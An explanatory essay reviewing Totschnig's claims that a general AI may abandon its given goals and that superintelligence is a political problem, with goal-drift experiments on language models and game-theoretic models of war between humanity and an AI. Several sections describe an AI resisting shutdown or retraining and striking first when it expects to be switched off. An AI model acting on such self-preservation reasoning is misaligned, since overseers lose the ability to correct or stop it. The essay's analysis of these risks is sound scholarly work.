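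Engineers have already built modest systems of this kind. Dennis describes an "ethical governor" by Arkin and colleagues that can veto an autonomous weapon's choice of target after checking it against the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Bremner and colleagues extended the idea so that the ethical component can also direct a system to consider further options. These components restrict how a system pursues its goal but don't give it a new one. Dennis sees no reason in principle why built-in values could not also give a system a new goal.

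Totschnig could reply that a general AI would question a built-in value just as it questions a built-in goal. But it would have to judge that value by some other value, and eventually it would run out of values to judge by. Children get many of their values from their parents long before they can assess them, and few people think this prevents them from becoming autonomous adults. An AI might likewise test its built-in values against each other and keep most of them. This possibility weakens Totschnig's claim that control is hopeless, but it doesn't guarantee that control would work. Dennis leaves open whether designers can make values permanent, and an AI with the wrong permanent values would be worse than one that could revise them.

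### What current models do with their goals

Current language models fall between the narrow machines that Totschnig had in mind in 2020 and the general AI he imagines. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, the same models manage a stock portfolio in one experiment and rank emergency patients in another. They can also explain what a value is and argue against filling the universe with paper clips. They still learn most of what they know in training, before anyone uses them, but they have much of the understanding that Totschnig's argument starts from.

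Engineers can change a system's goals by training it. Dung points out that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to collect as much of a specified reward as possible, researchers can train it to excel at almost any reward. Some video-game systems learned to move in circles forever because this earned more reward than playing properly. Dung takes this as some evidence for the orthogonality thesis, though he leaves open whether a superintelligence's much wider abilities could also develop under any reward. In these cases the engineers set the goal, whereas Totschnig claims that an AI could change its goal by thinking about it.

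Two recent studies instead tested whether a model keeps an assigned goal under pressure. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, told four models from Anthropic and OpenAI to manage a fictional fund and either maximise profit or minimise carbon emissions. Over 30 simulated quarters, news stories and emails pushed each model towards the opposite goal without ever telling it to switch. The drift score measured how far the share of money going into stocks that suited the assigned goal fell compared with a run without pressure, so a fall from 80% to 60% counted as 0.2. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for emissions. Drift fell significantly for every model when the instructions added that this was its "one and only goal".

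In *Inherited Goal Drift*, newer models from 2025 kept to their goal better, showing practically no drift over 30 steps of similar pressure. The experimenters then had them take over from an older model that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved further from the goal, while GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to what the instructions required. Some of the others seemed to identify the right goal but struggled to pursue it. The inherited drift looks more like copying a pattern than judging that a goal lacks value. Arike and colleagues also found that drift correlated with a growing tendency to match patterns as the context got longer.

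The models in the earlier study strayed further from maximising profit than from cutting emissions, which hints that their own preferences matter. *Inherited Goal Drift* also raises the possibility that a model may interpret an ambiguous goal to fit preferences it already has. But such preferences presumably come from training, so if they override an instruction, they are more like Dennis's built-in values than values an AI has found for itself.

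The experiment with emergency patients is closer to Totschnig's question because many people would reject the assigned goal. The model must put insured patients first, although critical patients have a 20% chance of dying at each step. It also receives messages urging it to prioritize by severity instead. A model that put the sickest patients first might have judged the goal invalid, given in to the pressure, or followed a habit from training. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could remove the pressure, ask some models to think about why their goal matters and others about something unrelated, and compare how many in each group abandon the goal.

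### Good news and bad news

Totschnig ends his 2020 paper with the good news that he considers the fear of a paper clip AI unfounded. The bad news is that he thinks the hope of controlling an AI at or above the human level is unfounded too.

He states the claim behind both verdicts with varying confidence. In one place he writes that we can be sure a general AI will not pursue just any goal we give it. Elsewhere he writes that it "may very well" change its final goal, or that it will evaluate the goal and "maybe" change it. Given the objections above, at most the weaker wording is defensible. That is enough for the bad news, since people can't count on an AI to serve them if it may change its goal. The good news requires much more, because a paper clip AI would have to give up its goal before it caused a disaster and replace it with one that left human beings alive.

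Totschnig's argument offers little help with that last condition. Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, pictures an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the path could end almost anywhere. If the tall order holds, the path can end only at the goal that objective morality prescribes. There may also be an intermediate case, with a limited number of possible endpoints.

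Even the goal that objective morality prescribes might be fatal to humans. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A superintelligence that discovered this would have a moral reason to stop making paper clips and instead convert all the matter it could, including human brains, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which would still kill everyone.

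Suppose Totschnig's argument made it 90% likely that any general AI would abandon the goal it was given. That would be ample reason to stop counting on an AI to stay loyal permanently. But a paper clip AI would still have a 10% chance of continuing to make paper clips, which is far too high to call the fear of such an AI unfounded.

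## Why he calls superintelligence a political problem

If a general AI may abandon the goal its makers gave it, people need some other basis for their safety. In his 2019 paper, Totschnig proposes looking for terms on which people and the AI could live together. He thinks the project of controlling a superintelligence probably rests on false assumptions about how intelligent agents behave, the same assumptions at issue in the dispute over final goals. He also thinks that trying to control a superintelligence might cause the catastrophe that supporters of control want to prevent. This second claim needs a separate argument, and he returned to it in 2023 and 2025.

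### What he means by "political"

For Totschnig, treating superintelligence as a political problem means asking how people can coexist with it peacefully under mutual vulnerability, meaning that humanity and an AI can each destroy or gravely harm the other, whereas treating it as a technological problem means asking how people can control what it does. He uses "political" more broadly in his 2022 course, which covers how to coexist with an AI equivalent to a human being, as well as conflicts among humans over who benefits from AI and over how to respond to such a machine. Solving the control problem would not settle these human conflicts, since they could arise even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, also complains that writers have framed the risks as a technical rather than a political challenge.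 But Pueyo locates the political problem in the economy, where machines are moving from being tools or consumer goods to taking part in decisions.

In the 2019 paper, Totschnig also offers a maxim on which to base relations with a superintelligence: "Do not antagonize the superintelligence by treating her like a tool or servant." Carayannis and Draper, who quote the maxim and apply his thesis to military AI, report that he places the AI in something like Hobbes's state of nature, where no higher authority can enforce agreements or protect either side. The maxim is a matter of prudence, so it applies even if the AI isn't conscious and has no moral rights, as long as the way people treat the AI affects how it acts.

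### An AI that regards people as a threat

Totschnig set out a war scenario in an extended abstract for a 2023 conference on computer ethics in Chicago, and developed it into an article for the journal *Foresight* in 2025. In his scenario, a general AI and humanity are vulnerable to each other. The AI comes to see people as a threat to its existence and deliberately tries to eliminate them, which could lead to all-out war. In the usual scenario, by contrast, an AI causes a disaster by carrying out its assigned objective in a way its makers did not anticipate.

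Totschnig says that Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Omohundro, Yampolskiy, Tegmark and Russell have all neglected this possibility. That seems too strong, since Bostrom's paper clip AI turns on people partly because they might interfere with it, and Omohundro expected almost any system to protect its goals against tampering. Totschnig adds an emphasis on how people behave once the AI exists. If he is right, safety depends partly on whether the AI has reason to expect an attack, and efforts to control it may give it such a reason.

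The scenario doesn't require the AI to revise its final goal. An AI that only ever wanted to prove theorems would still have a reason to prevent its shutdown, because it could prove none afterward. A reader can therefore reject all of Totschnig's claims about changing goals and still take the danger of war seriously.

### Who strikes first?

One of the 2023 abstract's keywords is "prisoner's dilemma", a standard model of two parties who would both do better by cooperating but who each have a reason not to. The made-up payoffs below illustrate it. The first number in each cell is the outcome's value to humanity, and the second is its value to the AI.

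| | AI stays peaceful | AI strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity stays peaceful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Humanity strikes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the AI does, humanity gets more by striking. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the AI is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if it isn't. The same holds for the AI, so both strike and get 1 each, although peace would have given them 3 each.

These payoffs fit a war of fear less well than they may seem to. They imply that each side would strike even if it were certain that the other was peaceful, perhaps to seize resources or to remove a possible threat for good. Suppose instead that a first strike is worth only 2, because the victim can hit back or because the attacker needs things the victim produces. Let $p$ be the probability that the other side stays peaceful. Staying peaceful is then the better choice if

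$$3p \;\geq\; 2p + 1(1-p)$$

which is true when $p$ is at least 50%. Both sides can now keep the peace indefinitely, but only if each has enough confidence in the other.

A threat of shutdown could make war more likely. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60% chance that humanity will stay peaceful. The expected value to it of staying peaceful is 1.8 and that of striking first is 1.6, so it doesn't attack. Then a government announces that it is preparing to shut the AI down as a precaution, and the AI's estimate falls to 40%. The expected value of peace is now 1.2 and that of a strike is 1.4. The announcement has given the AI a reason to attack, and people who realise this have more reason to strike first themselves.

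A credible warning that people will shut the AI down only if it attacks works differently, because it makes attacking less attractive. Such a warning might be what lowered the value of a first strike from 4 to 2. So it matters a lot whether the AI can avoid a shutdown by behaving peacefully. Totschnig's maxim also makes sense in this model. If peace means permanent servitude, it might be worth only 1.5 to the AI. The AI would then do better by striking, even if it completely trusted people not to strike.

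The model treats humanity as a single player, which it is not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers two rival states that can each race to build a superintelligence or pause, and uses an estimate of 15% for the risk of catastrophe. If both states fear catastrophe enough, they prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each still worries about pausing alone. If both are more afraid of being overtaken, they race even though the race may ruin them. A government in that position might struggle to reassure an AI that nobody will attack it, because the government can speak only for itself.

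### Rights and bargains

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein make a similar argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They model the conflict between humanity and an AI as a game with the same structure as the table above. Each side gets 3,000 in peace and 1,000 if both attack, while a successful attacker gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. For humanity, attacking means switching the AI off or forcibly retraining it. An AI that wants to keep its goals would lose everything by either step, though engineers might regard it as routine maintenance.

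Salib and Goldstein's remedy is to give AIs the legal right to own property and make contracts. An AI that could trade with people and keep its earnings would have more to lose from a war, whatever its goals were. In the table, if trade raised the value of peace from 3 to 5 for both sides, staying peaceful would again be worthwhile whenever the other side was at least 50% likely to do the same. This remedy is more specific than telling people not to treat a superintelligence as a servant. But it works only while the AI needs something people can supply and can expect them not to repeal its rights.

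Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, examines the problem through a bargaining model that the political scientist James Fearon published in 1995. War destroys things, so there is usually some deal that both sides should prefer to fighting. Suppose two sides are competing for resources worth 100, each has an even chance of winning, and each would lose 10 by going to war. Each can expect 40 from fighting, so both would do better with an even split, which gives them 50 each. This makes it puzzling that wars happen at all, and Goldstein thinks the usual explanations apply especially strongly to AI.

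One explanation is that the parties disagree about who would win. If both think they have a 70% chance, each expects 60 from war, and no division of 100 can give both that much. Goldstein considers such disagreement likely because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the weapons would be new, and AIs may analyse information very differently from humans.

A changing balance of power can also lead to war. Suppose the AI's chance of winning will rise from 50% this year to 90% next year. By then the AI can expect 80 from a war and humanity can expect nothing, so humanity could keep at most 20 in a deal. Fighting now is worth 40 to humanity. The AI could promise to leave humanity 45 forever, but after becoming stronger it would have little reason to keep the promise. In this case humanity has a reason to start the war because it is the side losing power.

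Under Totschnig's theory of goals, this commitment problem is worse. If an AI may change its final goal as it learns, it may also change its mind about a peace agreement it accepted sincerely. A treaty would have to rest on something more durable than the AI's present values, such as each side's continuing ability to hurt the other.

Two sides that want to limit a war still need obvious lines at which to stop. Human armies can agree to spare cities and civilians or to stay behind a border, because both sides have them. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, so it isn't clear what it would gain from such a rule. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems physical territory, partly to create points of similarity. He also suggests citizenship in existing states or a separate democratic state for AIs, and warns that enslaving them within existing states would give them a strong incentive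 to start a civil war.

Goldstein also proposes measuring AI capabilities better, capping how fast they improve, and designing AIs that process information more like humans. Engineers and regulators would do this work, and the cap is clearly a form of control. An AI could regard it as hostile, but without it, the shift in power might give people a reason to attack. So Goldstein's version of the political approach depends on some of the work that Totschnig's title seems to set aside.

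### How long would both sides be vulnerable?

All these bargains depend on neither side being able to overpower the other, so Goldstein restricts his analysis to a wide middle range of AI power. AIs much weaker than humans would pose little risk, and people could presumably control them. He thinks strategic models are uninteresting for vastly stronger AIs, just as nobody needs a theory of war to explain what happens when a person steps on an anthill.

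This is awkward for a thesis about superintelligence, which would probably lie beyond that range. Totschnig's later texts fit the premise better, because the 2022 course is about an AI equivalent to humans and the war papers are about artificial general intelligence. Also, even a brilliant AI would be vulnerable to people if it ran in a few data centres and depended on them to maintain the power supply. It would be safe from them only once it could defend and repair its own hardware.

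*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) doubts that people could rely on negotiation after that. An invasive species is a closer comparison for such AI than a predator, which needs its prey to survive and so can't hunt it to extinction. Companies design AI systems to do the things people now do, so those systems may not need people, and native species often fare badly against invaders with large advantages.

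*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is more hopeful. Economists and political scientists have long studied how weaker subjects can restrain a powerful ruler, and the paper argues that even a superintelligence would cooperate if humanity could credibly threaten to punish misbehaviour. This usefully corrects the idea that a stronger party never has to bargain, but the argument depends on humanity having some punishment that the AI cannot prevent. Kings had to bargain partly because they needed their subjects' taxes and labour, which an AI that ran its own factories might not need.

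Nobody knows how long the middle period would last. Tom Davidson estimated in 2023 that it could take about three years to get from general AI to a superintelligence more capable than all of humanity combined. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that some still doubt AI can produce such rapid change, and cites the philosopher David Thorstad as one of the strongest critics. If the change takes decades, people and AIs might have time to build institutions and test each other's promises. Many treaties take more than three years to negotiate, and such a rapid shift in power would also be a reason for war. Totschnig's proposal therefore works best if AI progress is slow, or if people can slow it down.

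### A treaty with a superintelligence

Carayannis and Draper agree with Totschnig that the problem is primarily political and apply his thesis to relations between states. They distinguish a war in which a government uses a superintelligence to dominate the world from one that the superintelligence starts for itself. They expect politicians to interfere with whatever values engineers try to build in. A government might change a system meant to benefit humanity so that it serves the nation or the ruling party, making it less trustworthy and more warlike.

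Carayannis and Draper propose a Universal Global Peace Treaty, under which states would renounce war with each other and take complaints to the United Nations. They suggest it take effect once 40 countries ratify it. An optional protocol would cover civil wars, and a separate convention would ban general AI and superintelligence weapons. The treaty is meant to reduce the chance that a nuclear power attacks a rival close to building a superintelligence. It would also show a new AI that much of humanity wanted peace, and they raise the possibility of inviting the AI to sign.

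To judge whether a signature on the treaty would mean anything, Carayannis and Draper draw on a study of why Britain and the United States joined the 1949 Geneva Conventions. It found that both governments acted partly from self-interest and partly to keep their standing among "civilized" states. Those governments had to go on dealing with each other, whereas an AI that could do without people would have much less to lose from their disapproval. Carayannis and Draper concede that there is probably little hope for much of humanity if a superintelligence takes a purely realist view of power. The treaty seems more promising as a way to reduce conflict among humans, since concern for reputation has had at least some effect on them in the past.

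### The political case for control

Torres (2019), in *Superintelligence and the future of governance*, starts from a political problem and reaches the opposite conclusion from Totschnig's. New technologies are giving small groups the power to do enormous damage. Some scholars want states to respond with mass surveillance, but Torres argues that the same technologies are also undermining states' ability to enforce the law. The only plausible solution Torres currently sees is a friendly superintelligence that governs the world under a new social contract. If so, the control problem deserves priority for political reasons.

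Totschnig can't easily dismiss the premise, because he holds a very similar view. In *The impending self-destruction of human civilization*, a seminar programme, Totschnig (2025) warns that technological progress puts ever more destructive power into the hands of ever smaller groups. Unless people drastically change how they organise society, he expects a terrorist attack, a laboratory accident or a world war to become steadily more likely to destroy civilisation. AI is not one of these three threats. Torres's candidate for a drastic change would require people to give up mutual vulnerability altogether and depend on the AI's friendliness. If Totschnig is right that nobody can guarantee that friendliness, this change could be as dangerous as the threats it is meant to prevent. But then he needs another way to prevent them, and peaceful coexistence with an AI would not by itself stop a human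 terrorist.

Bostrom is also a less suitable opponent than the title of the 2019 paper suggests. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) say that superintelligence would bring "a host of political challenges and opportunities", and their first version dates from 2016, a year before Totschnig's paper appeared online. They ask what governments and companies should aim for, given that people disagree about values, and group their answers under efficiency, allocation, population and process. They worry that developers will neglect safety in a race, that a cheap doomsday device will require unprecedented global cooperation, and that economic competition will erode protections for artificial minds. Research into methods of AI control is one of the aims they list.

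Bostrom and his colleagues address the same kind of conflict among humans as Totschnig's course does, but differ from him over whether people should also prepare to deal with an AI as a party to a settlement. They consider giving some actor a decisive strategic advantage that it could use to stabilise the world, which would end mutual vulnerability.

Political theory can also help us control AI. *The state as a model for AI control and alignment* compares superintelligent systems made up of many agents to states, which also combine different intelligences to achieve things no individual could. Constitutions are partly an attempt to make officials act on citizens' behalf, so the limits they set are both political and a means of control.

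Totschnig's warning applies most strongly to measures that threaten an AI after it has acquired its own goals, such as a plan to shut it down no matter how it behaves. It applies less strongly to attempts to give an AI peaceful values during its first training, before there is an agent with anything to defend. An AI that already wanted people to flourish would also be easier to make peace with.
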